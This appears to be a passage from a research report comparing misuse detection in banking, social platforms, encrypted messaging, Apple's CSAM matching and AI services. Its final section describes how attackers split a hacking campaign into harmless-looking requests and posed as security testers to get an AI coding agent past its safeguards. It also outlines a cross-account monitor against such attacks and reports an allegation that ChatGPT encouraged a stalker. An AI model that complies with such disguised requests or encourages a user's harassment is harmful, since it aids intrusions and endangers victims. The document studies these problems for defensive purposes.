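Dutch banks had already tried pooling real payments. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands in July 2020 (Siegers, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, 2024). ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that they had combined a year of transactions in a pilot, and that they planned to replace five screening models with one. The company replaced names with codes and monitored only corporate clients, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*.

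The government proposed a law that would have allowed much more, covering all the business payments of the five largest banks' customers and payments between private individuals of €100 or more. In a letter to the finance minister, *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (2023), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) objected that a private company would continuously check some 10 billion payments a year by 35 million customers, nearly all of whom had given no cause for suspicion. Payments can reveal a person's health, religion and politics, and together they give a detailed picture of how someone lives.

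The authority accepted that replacing names with codes would reduce the harm from a data leak, but objected that the company would still analyse each person's payments and that the results could still count against that person. The authority also argued that nobody had shown how well the existing rules worked, and that a national system was a doubtful answer to an international crime. Aurora's results only partly support that last argument, because its national pools missed the foreign parts of a network but still found many launderers.

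The letter also cites figures on how rare known laundering is. Dutch banks were reporting about 68,000 unusual transactions a year, and the authorities judged 15,000 of them suspicious, or 1.5 for every million payments. The true rate is higher because much laundering goes unreported, but a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would still flag about 10 million honest payments a year.

European law stopped the scheme. In February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that the joint monitoring did not comply with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. That July the banks decided to wind down the existing operation for this reason, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). They said they would look for a model that the new law allowed. Most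 of the EU package applies from 2027, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *National supervision of banks*, and the consultancy Projective Group expects it to let other partnerships share information (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025). Because the banks closed the operation for legal reasons, the closure is little evidence of whether pooling caught more launderers.

### Customers who lose their accounts

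A bank can usually fix a wrongly refused card payment with a phone call, but a customer wrongly suspected of money laundering may lose the account. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that up to 95% of the alerts in many banks' systems are false. Most alerts lead only to a check by staff, but banks also have reason to drop customers who look risky, because regulators can punish a bank for missing a launderer.

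In *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk (CDA)* (Van Dijk and Van Weyenberg, 2024), a Dutch member of parliament and the finance minister discussed a news report that small businesses were losing their bank accounts because of strict anti-laundering rules. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in its 2025–26 session that banks still did too little to match their checks to the actual risk and sometimes asked customers unnecessary questions. There seems to be no public count of accounts that Dutch banks closed by mistake.

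Sharing information can make such a mistake worse. The proposed Dutch law would have required a bank to ask whether other institutions had rejected an applicant for integrity reasons. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned parliament that people could become "unbankable", rightly or wrongly, and that their only remedy would be an expensive court case.

### What banks know that AI providers do not

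Card issuers learn fairly quickly whether they judged a payment correctly, because cardholders report payments they did not make. In the Belgian data, every payment had a fraud label within two weeks. Such labels made a large difference in Hertha. Models trained on known cases found 39% of illicit accounts from payment-system data. Models that looked for unusual accounts found 6%, and more than 90% of the accounts these models flagged were innocent. Laundering produces fewer reliable labels than card fraud because it often has no victim who checks a statement. AI misuse is even harder to label, because an intruder who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it and the provider may never hear about the break-in.

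An issuer also knows roughly what each mistake costs. If a payment has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, would cost $L$ if it were, and would cost $C$ in lost business and annoyance if the issuer wrongly refused it, then refusing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{L+C}.$$

With $C$ at €5, the issuer should refuse an €80 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 6%, and a €1,000 payment if it is above 0.5%. An AI provider has no comparable figure for $L$, because a list of server accounts may lead to no harm, or it may help someone shut down a hospital.

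Banks have to verify who their customers are, whereas many AI providers require much less identification. Verification ties a person's history to that person, which makes it harder for a fraudster to start again with a clean record, but also harder for an honest customer who was wrongly banned.

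## Hate speech and harassment on social platforms

A social platform has far more text than a card issuer, but the same words can be an insult, a joke between friends or a quotation. Platforms therefore often look beyond the post itself to the conversation around it, the author's record, or the accounts the author follows and shares posts from. Researchers have tested all three, with less consistent results than in email or payments.

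### The conversation around a post

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of paid workers judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. A second group judged the same comments but also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The previous comment can matter a good deal. For example, "Great argument!" looks friendly, but one editor wrote it in reply to a comment that called someone stupid.

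The groups with and without context disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine looked toxic only with context, and four only without it. Toxic comments were rare, so the 5.2% figure understates the importance of context. The nine were more than half of the 16 comments that the group with context judged toxic. With such small numbers, some of the difference may be ordinary disagreement between people.

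Context helped software much less. The researchers collected labels for another 20,000 comments, tested detectors with and without the previous comment, and found no consistent improvement. The two strongest detectors did slightly better with context, one rising from an AUC of 0.793 to 0.819, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each test contained only about 30 toxic comments, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

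On Twitter, context changed far more labels, and mostly in the other direction, from abusive to not abusive. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, paid workers to label 8,018 tweets along with the conversation before them. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. In one tweet, read alone, someone seemed to be swearing and angrily hanging up the phone. The tweet before it showed that the writer was playing along with a joke about a phone call.

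When the workers saw tweets without context, they largely treated swearing as abuse. The correlation between swearing and an abusive label was 0.77 for tweets alone and 0.39 for tweets in context. A text-only classifier trained on the labels made without context would also largely treat swearing as abuse. Even if it reproduced those labels perfectly, at least 46% of the tweets it flagged would be ones that workers considered harmless after reading the conversation.

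The two studies probably reached opposite results because people write differently on the two sites. Wikipedia's editors are mostly polite on the surface, so context exposes sarcasm, while Twitter users swear a lot and context shows when they are bantering. A moderator might therefore use the conversation to catch more abuse on Wikipedia and to avoid false alarms on Twitter.

Menini and colleagues also found that detectors performed worse on labels given in context. BERT, a language model, had an F1 score of 89 out of 100 on single tweets, but about 76 when it used the conversation to match the new labels. Most of the gap remained when both tests had the same number of abusive tweets. This does not show that the conversation made BERT worse, because the labels changed too, and the researchers did not test a text-only detector on the labels given in context.

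Current language models are far larger than BERT and follow conversations much better, so neither study shows how well a current model would do. Anthropic's 2026 weapons filter became harder to fool once it read requests and replies together, which suggests that current models can make good use of surrounding text.

### The author and the author's network

A single fact about an author helps very little. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) describes a study in which adding the author's gender to a text detector raised its F1 score from 73.89 to 73.93. A detector for comments on a Greek news site improved from an AUC of 0.792 to 0.807 when its input included which user had written each comment. Another detector gained more from the author's recent tweets and similar tweets by other people, which raised its F1 score from 70.3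 to 77.4.

An author's connections can provide evidence even when the author has written little. In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues used 16,202 tweets that earlier researchers had labelled racist, sexist or neither. They mapped which of the tweets' authors followed one another, then used software to turn each author's place in the map into a list of 200 numbers, so that authors with similar connections had similar lists. The detector used these lists alongside the text.

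The profiles raised the overall F1 score from 83.8 to 87.6, and the score for sexist tweets from 72.1 to 82.5. They helped with tweets such as 'Just "her body" right?', which the text detector had labeled harmless. A detector that used only the profiles scored 70.9 on sexist tweets, close to the text detector's score, but about a third of the tweets it labeled sexist were not sexist.

Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, judged whole accounts instead of single tweets. They collected up to 200 tweets from each of 100,386 users, then paid workers to read 4,972 of the profiles. The workers considered 544 of these users hateful. Hateful users wrote fewer words about hate, anger and violence than other users did, and more about love and work, so a search for angry language would have missed many of them. About 41% of hateful users'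 retweets were of other hateful users.

Detectors that used only the content of a user's tweets reached an AUC of 0.88. A graph neural network that also used the tweets of the people each user retweeted reached 0.95. Adding activity data, such as how often someone posted, made almost no difference. As in some of the payment studies, the comparison changed the model as well as the data, so the added tweets may not explain all of the improvement.

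The researchers also chose which profiles to label partly by how close each user was, in the retweet network, to people who used certain hateful terms. This could have made the network look more useful than it is. But they found a similar gain, from about 0.88 to 0.93, when they predicted which accounts Twitter would suspend, and they had not chosen those accounts this way.

Judging accounts lowers recall. *Like Sheep Among Wolves* (2018), an earlier paper from the same project, warns that people who post hate only occasionally may be harder to detect.

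### When a detector learns to recognise people

Mishra and colleagues took their tweets from one of the most popular datasets in the field. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users had written 65% of its hateful tweets. One user had written 96% of the racist tweets, and another had written 44% of the sexist ones. The researchers calculated that a program that recognised only those two users, and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless, would have an F1 score of 87, about the same as the best detector in the follower study.

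Most studies split a dataset at random, training a detector on some tweets and testing it on the rest. When a few people write most of the hateful tweets, their tweets end up on both sides of the split. The detector can then score well by learning one person's favourite topics and phrases, which doesn't help it recognise hateful tweets from anyone else. To check for this, researchers can split the data by author, so that no one's tweets appear in both the training and test data.

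Arango and colleagues ran this check on two leading detectors whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94. After they corrected other errors in the original tests, the scores fell to 73 and 80. When they also separated the authors, the scores fell to 44 and 35, and the detectors caught only 15% and 4% of hateful tweets. In these last tests, the detectors only had to identify hateful tweets, not distinguish racism from sexism, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the drop is far too large for this difference to explain.

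Both detectors read only text, so the check did not directly test the benefit of adding authors' profiles or networks. The follower study is open to the same objection, because an author's profile was identical on every tweet and could have let the detector recognize the author. Much of the ten-point gain on sexist tweets may come from this. The objection applies less to the racist tweets. One person wrote nearly all of them, yet the profiles alone found almost none, so the profiles cannot have identified that person reliably. When profiles were combined with text, the gain on racist tweets was only about three points.

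The study by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence that a user's network adds something to text, because each user was a single case in the data and so could not appear in both the training and test sets. However, the study concerns hateful accounts, not individual posts.

Recognising repeat offenders is useful, but a platform can do that with a list of past violations. It needs a detector mainly for people it has not caught before. Text detectors can learn to find them if the training data is varied enough. When Arango and colleagues limited each person to 250 tweets per category and added hateful tweets from other people, the two detectors scored 78 and 76, even with no author in both the training and test data.

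Privacy rules can prevent researchers from detecting this problem. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of another dataset which messages came from the same person. The organisers refused, citing European privacy law and their view that hate speech detection should be about language, not users. Identifying each author by a code number instead of a name would have allowed the check with less loss of privacy.

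### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

Facebook uses network context on a far larger scale, mainly against fake and hijacked accounts. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that judges accounts by what they connect to, including friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses. For example, it can calculate the average age of an account's friends, or look at other accounts registered from the same address. It usually goes two steps out, to friends of friends, and samples up to 50 neighbours for each calculation. These calculations produce more than 20,000 features per account.

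The system ignores the account's own features. In an early experiment, a spam detector learned to rely on whether a user had posted a link. It flagged almost everyone who had, and spammers could avoid it by putting the link in a picture. Attackers can easily change their own behaviour but have little control over how many friend requests their friends send.

Facebook trains the system in two stages because human review of accounts is slow and expensive. A neural network first learns from about 30 million rough labels from automated rules, older detectors and user reports. It reduces the 20,000 features to roughly a hundred numbers. Separate models for each kind of abuse then learn from those numbers and 240,000 labels from trained reviewers. When a user appeals, a reviewer checks the account, and the result is added to the training data.

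Over more than two years, the system led Facebook to act against hundreds of millions of accounts. Xu and colleagues compared that number with an estimate of how many abusive accounts remained, and concluded that the system had cut abusive accounts by about 27% beyond what other defences caught. This is a substantial gain because these accounts had already got past simpler checks, but most such accounts still stayed up. The conference slides for *Deep Entity Classification* put abusive accounts at about 5% of monthly active users, so abuse is much more common on Facebook than fraud is in email, which makes good precision easier to achieve.

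We can learn little from the 27% about hate speech or harassment by ordinary people, because Xu and colleagues left out real users who break the rules from their own accounts. They did so because there are relatively few of these users and other systems handle them. Fake accounts tend to have odd connections because people create them in bulk, but a man who harasses his former wife may have the same friends, groups and phone as before.

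### Why the target matters in harassment

Whether a message is harassment often depends on what the recipient wants, as with the note to a former partner. None of the author and network studies above captures this, because they look at the author's ties to people other than the recipient. Mishra and colleagues' 2021 review identifies the lack of information about the target as a gap in the detectors it covers.

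A social platform can learn that messages are unwanted when the target blocks or reports the sender. Encrypted services depend heavily on these reports. The platform can also see whether the target ever replied, and whether a new account started writing to them soon after they blocked another. Using these records is easier to justify than examining the sender's friends, because the information comes from the person the platform is trying to protect.

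An AI company usually has no such information about the people its users discuss. In March 2026 Brett Dadig, of Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty to 11 counts, including cyberstalking and interstate stalking, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). Between May and November 2025 he had harassed and threatened 11 women, several of whom worked at gyms. He followed women from work, turned up at their homes and posted their names and locations online. Two of them obtained protection orders, which he violated. When gyms banned him and people reported him to the police in one city, he moved on to another. In October a court sentenced him to years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

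Dadig relied on a chatbot's advice while stalking the women. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT, which he called his "therapist" and "best friend". ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to visit more gyms to find women and to continue his podcast despite the "haters". Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear that this account comes at least partly from Dadig himself. Prosecutors did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing, according to FindLaw.

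OpenAI could have known whatever Dadig typed into ChatGPT. Asking how to meet women at a gym or for encouragement about a podcast is harmless from most people. Others held most of the facts that made his behaviour criminal. The courts had the protection orders, the gyms had the bans, and anyone could hear the threats on his podcast. Prosecutors have not said in their announcements whether he told ChatGPT about any of this.

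If he did, the conversation would have given ChatGPT enough reason to tell him to leave the women alone, without any rating of his account. If he did not, his history would have shown a man who spent months asking about women and complaining about his critics. Many lonely people's histories would look much the same. To learn more, OpenAI would have needed his legal name and access to court records. To recognise a question about a particular victim, it would also have needed the names of the women the orders protected. Some victims would object to an AI company holding that information. Victims also could not report the conversations themselves, because they would not know about them.

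OpenAI had much clearer evidence in another case. Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026) reports that he accepted a plea deal in August 2026. El Imparcial's *Hombre de Florida usó ChatGPT para describir cómo asesinaría a su exnovia* (2026) reports that he had also revealed that he had bought several weapons and claimed to be watching her schedule. OpenAI could recognize the danger from the text without knowing anything else about their relationship, but it would have no such evidence against a stalker who asked only for dating advice.

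### Guilt by association

Network detectors work because people tend to connect with others like themselves. But a journalist who follows extremists to report on them has some of the same connections as their supporters, and so does someone who stays in touch with a hateful brother. A detector that counts those connections against them penalises them for what other people wrote.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could lead a platform to suspend people for "contextual" factors rather than for anything specific they posted. They suggest using the detector only to flag accounts for human review. This helps if reviewers judge the posts independently, but a reviewer who sees a high score may read an ambiguous joke less charitably. Review also takes some privacy from the people flagged, even if the reviewer clears them.

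Another safeguard is to use information about authors only to interpret particular comments, and never to label the authors abusive. Mishra and colleagues recommend this in their 2021 review, partly because a platform might otherwise stop someone with an abusive past from joining a conversation meant to repair the harm. This safeguard prevents platforms from penalizing people who haven't written anything, but a sarcastic comment would still be more likely to be judged abusive if its author had abusive friends.

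Other users who notice that such a system is harsher on one community can exploit it by reporting that community's harmless comments, expecting the platform to remove some of them. Decisions based on a user's network are also harder to appeal. A platform can show someone the insult it objected to, but it can hardly explain a score that came from the behaviour of friends of friends without exposing those people.

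### Dialect and community

Text-only classifiers also make unfair mistakes. People from different backgrounds may judge the same dialect differently, and a classifier learns the judgments of whoever labelled its examples. Some communities also use words among themselves that would be slurs from an outsider. Mishra and colleagues argue in the 2021 review that knowing who is speaking, and to whom, can prevent such errors. But to use this information directly, a platform would have to record or guess people's ethnicity, religion or sexuality. Many people would consider that worse than occasionally having a post wrongly deleted, and a wrong guess could make the classifier's error worse.

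The review advises against relying on simple traits such as race or gender and considers patterns learned from networks safer, which seems too optimistic. If people mostly befriend others of the same religion, a detector that uses these patterns can treat a religious group differently even without a field for religion. Leaving the trait out also makes the bias harder to find, because the platform then has no record of who belongs to which group and can't compare error rates between them.

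The conversation around a post can correct some of these errors with less intrusion on privacy. Workers in the Twitter study relied much less on swearing as a sign of abuse when they saw the earlier messages, and they did not need to know anyone's background. Those messages were part of the same public exchange, so reading them to understand a reply fits their original setting better than profiling the author's friends does.

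## Moderation where the provider cannot read the content

A platform can use the earlier messages in a conversation only if it can read them. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the recipient's device can unscramble what the sender's device scrambled. WhatsApp has encrypted messages this way by default since 2016. The provider knows a good deal about who is sending messages but very little about their content, so WhatsApp comes close to a test of detecting misuse from user context alone.

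A provider that cannot read messages still learns a user's phone number, mobile carrier and internet address at registration. Later it can see how often the account sends messages, how many groups it creates and how many people it adds to them. Profile photos are not encrypted, and WhatsApp scans them for child abuse images. Recipients can also block a sender or report a message, and reporting a message lets the provider read it.

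### Bulk messaging on WhatsApp

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes how the company looked for accounts that sent messages in bulk or automatically, and acted at three stages of an account's life.

WhatsApp first screened accounts at registration. Every account needs a working phone number, and SIM cards are easy to buy one at a time but hard to get by the thousand. WhatsApp also checked whether anyone had recently abused a similar number and whether the registration came from a network with a suspicious history. Anonymous credentials, which let people prove a fact about themselves without saying who they are, might serve a similar purpose to phone numbers while revealing less about users.

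Once an account was active, WhatsApp looked at how it behaved. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly automated. Spam software may also fail to trigger the typing indicator. A new account that writes to dozens of people who have not saved its number is harder to judge, because it may belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new phone. In such cases, WhatsApp also considered how suspicious the registration had looked to help it decide.

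The third stage began when recipients blocked or reported an account. A group could organise reports to get an innocent person banned, so WhatsApp weighted reports instead of simply counting them. A report about a first message from an unknown number counted for more. If the reported person had not started the conversation, WhatsApp checked whether the people reporting them were acting together.

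In the three months before the paper appeared, WhatsApp had 1.5 billion monthly users and banned over two million accounts a month. More than 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user report. About 20% of bans came at registration, before the account had sent anything to report. Of the remaining bans, about 69% still came without a recent report. WhatsApp could evidently act on most of the bulk senders it found based on their behaviour alone.

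WhatsApp calls mistaken bans rare but gives no rate for them and no estimate of the abusive accounts it missed, so we can't tell how accurate its detection was. If it wrongly banned one user in 10,000 each month, that would be 150,000 people, or 7.5% of two million bans. WhatsApp also trained its models to predict which accounts it was likely to ban, so they could repeat its past mistakes, for example by treating everyone on a network that abusers had once shared as suspicious. Users could appeal, but WhatsApp might ask them for more information first, so a wrongly banned person could lose some privacy as well as the account.

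### Which kinds of abuse show up in behaviour

Context helps more against bulk messaging than against threats or illegal images, because the offence in bulk messaging lies largely in the behaviour, while either of the others needs only one message. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services about which methods they found most useful against 12 kinds of abuse. She sent the survey to 58 people between April and June 2021 and analysed answers from 13, who represented 11 companies and organisations. They answered for services including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Instagram's messaging service and Wikidata, and several kept their employer anonymous.

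All 13 used reports of abuse. Nine used metadata about messages or accounts, and nine scanned content automatically. The table shows how many ranked each method most useful. The others said they did not know or gave no ranking.

| Type of abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child sexual exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
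| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| False or misleading information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Metadata did best against spam, bots and misinformation, which often involve many accounts or messages. All the votes for it came from the ten large services, probably because small sites have too few accounts to establish what behaviour is normal. Among the nine services that also scanned content, metadata narrowly came first for bots.

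For harassment, most of the votes went to user reports, which makes sense because whether a message is harassment depends on whether the recipient wants it. Child sexual abuse images are an offence in themselves, and the sender and recipient may both want to keep them secret. The metadata of two people who exchange such images once a week can look like that of two friends.

Poor reporting tools may also explain part of that result. Of the 12 services that let users report abuse within the app, only eight let them report child abuse images. Pfefferkorn cites a small study at Facebook, which concluded that people who shared such images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers three to one. Some recipients would presumably have reported those images if reporting had been easy.

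Eight of the nine services that used metadata used it against child abuse images, though no respondent ranked it first. Several respondents said that metadata prompted a human moderator to look at an account. On an encrypted service, the moderator could read only messages that a recipient had reported, so metadata would be less useful there than the survey suggests.

The survey is only a rough guide. It recruited mainly through personal contacts, did not define "most useful", and gave Lobste.rs, a site with 2,000 monthly users, the same weight as WhatsApp, which has two billion. User reports also have problems. When Twitter let people in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports led to action. But the survey answers support Pfefferkorn's main conclusion that encryption makes some abuse much harder to find and may make little difference to the rest. She expects detection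 to suffer most for child abuse images, followed by phishing and grooming.

### What telephone records reveal

A provider that collects only metadata can still learn things people would not tell a colleague. The Stanford researchers Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested this in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016). More than 800 volunteers installed an app that copied the numbers, times and lengths of their communications from their phones' logs, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The app collected records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

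*MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2014), an earlier report on 546 of the volunteers, explains the method. The researchers looked up the phone numbers in two public directories, Yelp and Google Places, and identified 18% of them. This was enough to show that 57% of the volunteers had been in contact with a health service, 10% with a legal service and 8% with a mental health or family service. For 15 people who had been in contact with a religious organisation and had stated their religious status on Facebook, the researchers guessed that each belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most. The guess was correct for 11 of them.

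Several calls together could reveal more than any one of them. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy, and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers inferred a heart condition and confirmed it from public sources. Another had a long early-morning call with her sister, called Planned Parenthood several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks. Planned Parenthood provides abortions as well as contraception and other care. The researchers decided the matter was too sensitive to ask her about.

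Relationship status was also fairly easy to guess. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), which gives preliminary results from the same project, reports that the researchers could identify about six in ten people who had a partner while mislabelling relatively few single people. They could identify more than eight in ten if they accepted mislabelling a third of single people. Only about a quarter of the volunteers let strangers see their relationship status on Facebook.

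The volunteers chose to install the app, so they were not a random sample and the percentages may not hold for everyone. Some of the inferences may also be wrong. One volunteer contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop selling smoking equipment within three weeks. Mutchler saw this as a sign of someone starting to grow marijuana, according to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*. But the volunteer could also be a smoker who has just moved house and wants to grow tomatoes. A false inference can harm a person as much as a true one if the police or an insurer acts on it.

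The records also expose people other than the account holder. American intelligence analysts could examine a suspect's contacts and those contacts' own contacts. The Stanford researchers estimated that this would include about 25,000 people, starting from a single phone.

Detecting spam does not require records this detailed. A provider can count how many messages an account sends in a minute without recording who receives them. All nine services that used metadata in Pfefferkorn's survey relied on the frequency of activity, while only five used a user's network of contacts. Finding coordinated accounts is more intrusive because the provider has to know what connects them. How long the provider keeps the records matters a great deal in both cases, since one call to a cardiologist reveals much less than six months of calls.

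### Apple's plan to count matches

In August 2021 Apple proposed a way to find child sexual abuse images without looking at people's other photos. The plan covered photos that users uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple could open those photos at the time, but it designed the check so that it would not need to. The system would look only for images that child safety organisations already knew about. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) sets out the main steps:

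1. Child safety organisations turn known abuse images into hashes, which are codes that stay the same if someone slightly crops or recolours the picture. Apple encrypts the list of hashes and puts it on every phone.
2. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes its hash and compares it with the encrypted list. The phone does not learn whether the photo matched.
3. The phone puts the hash and a simplified copy of the photo, such as a low-resolution version, in a "safety voucher". It locks the voucher with two layers of encryption and uploads it with the photo.
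4. Apple's server can remove the outer layer only if the photo's hash is on the list.
5. Each matching voucher then gives the server one share of the key to the inner layer. With enough shares, the server can rebuild the key and open the matching vouchers.

The last step uses a method called secret sharing. Suppose the server needs two shares. The phone picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and puts a different point from that line in each voucher. One point tells the server nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Two points fix the line and reveal the key. If the server needs $k$ shares, the phone uses a random curve

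$$f(z)=s+a_1z+a_2z^2+\dots+a_{k-1}z^{k-1},$$

where $s$ is the key. Any $k$ points determine the curve, while $k-1$ points leave every possible key equally likely. (The real calculation uses a finite set of numbers.) Apple planned to set the threshold at 30 matching photos.

Secret sharing hides the vouchers' contents, but the server could still count how many outer layers it had removed. Apple therefore had each phone add some synthetic vouchers, which look like matches but contain only noise. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) explains that below the threshold, the server can pick out the real and synthetic matches as a group, but cannot tell which are real. It therefore knows the largest number of real matches an account could have, and that all the other photos did not match. Other protocols hide this information too, but they did not meet Apple's limits on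 communication and speed. Apple's own statement, that its servers would learn nothing about a user's photos below the threshold, was less exact.

### Why the threshold prevents most false alarms

The hash sometimes matches an innocent photo. In a reply to critics, Apple (2021) reported three false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher.

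At that rate, someone with 10,000 photos should expect $\lambda=0.01$ false matches. If errors are independent, the chance of at least $k$ of them is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

This gives about a 1% chance of one false match and about a 1 in 6 million chance of three. A system that reported people after a single match would wrongly report about 10,000 of every million such users. Apple's target was a less than one in a trillion chance of a user crossing the threshold by accident. A threshold of 30 would meet that target even for someone with five million photos.

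The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that false matches are independent. People often take many nearly identical photos in a row, and these can share a hash. Bhowmick and colleagues count each photo separately even when two have the same hash. In an extreme case, all 10,000 photos would come in sets of 30 that shared a hash. A false match on any one of the roughly 333 sets would then produce 30 matches at once, and the chance of this happening would be about 1 in 3,000. Apple had two further checks to catch such errors. A second, different hash would test the simplified copies, and then an employee would look at them before Apple closed the account or reported anyone.

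The threshold also lowers recall, because someone with 20 known abuse images would go undetected. So would someone with thousands of new images that no organisation had yet put on the list, and anyone could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. For the images it covered, though, the design used the content itself, which metadata-based detection cannot do, while keeping nearly all of it hidden from Apple.

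### Objections and withdrawal

Critics mostly accepted the cryptography and worried about who would control the list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and some security researchers warned that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). The security blog Educated Guesswork points out that the software has no information about what the images on the list show, so if someone added a banned political cartoon, the software would look for people who had saved it.

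Apple replied that it would include a hash only if child safety organisations under at least two governments had each supplied it. Every user in the world would have the same list, so nobody could secretly target one person, and outside auditors could check how Apple had built it. If a cartoon got onto the list, Apple's reviewers would see that it was not child abuse and would not report the user. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of images.

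These safeguards make it difficult for one government to misuse the system secretly. They are weaker against governments that cooperate, or against a law that openly requires Apple to search for something else. The encryption limits what Apple can see with a given list, but the contents of the list and the instructions to reviewers depend on Apple's ability to keep its promise. Once Apple had built such a search, it would also have a harder time saying that one was technically impossible. Safety signals, short alerts that an AI provider might draw from sealed logs, would raise the same problem, because whoever defines misuse can later widen the definition.

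Kulshrestha and Mayer shared these fears. Pfefferkorn notes that they had designed a similar system for encrypted services and then called it dangerous. Mayer also co-wrote the telephone study.

Apple put the system on hold within weeks of announcing it. By September 2023 it had scrapped the system, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. Apple therefore never showed how many offenders the system would have caught.

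Apple did keep Communication Safety, another feature from the same announcement, and introduced it in December 2021. Software on a child's device blurs photos that seem to contain nudity and warns the child before they view or send one. It is now on by default for children, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* web page. In the 2021 design, Apple learned nothing about the messages or the warnings, and the only effect of a false alarm on an older child was an unnecessary warning. Such a feature can help a child who does not want to receive these images, but it does not stop two adults from trading them willingly.

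## AI misuse spread across sessions and accounts

Unlike WhatsApp, an AI provider can usually read what its users write, but it can still miss an attack if it judges each conversation separately. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

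Attackers can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless, as the hackers did in this campaign. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually noticed them because the activity went on for so long. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the full extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as they found them.

The investigators could detect the automation and the number of targets only by looking at many sessions together, since a single request to list the services on a network would have revealed neither. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person can type. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote back, so it was evidently sorting through stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader. From these patterns, Anthropic estimated that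 AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

Anthropic did not explain how it linked the accounts or how long the campaign had run before anyone noticed. The case therefore shows that linking sessions can expose an attack, but not whether it can do so early enough to stop the attack.

### A monitor that compares requests from different accounts

A stateful monitor is a detector that remembers earlier activity and judges a new request together with it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that is fast enough to work while the user waits for an answer. It handles each request in five steps:

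1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster of similar requests, which can come from any account. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
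4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the highest scores.
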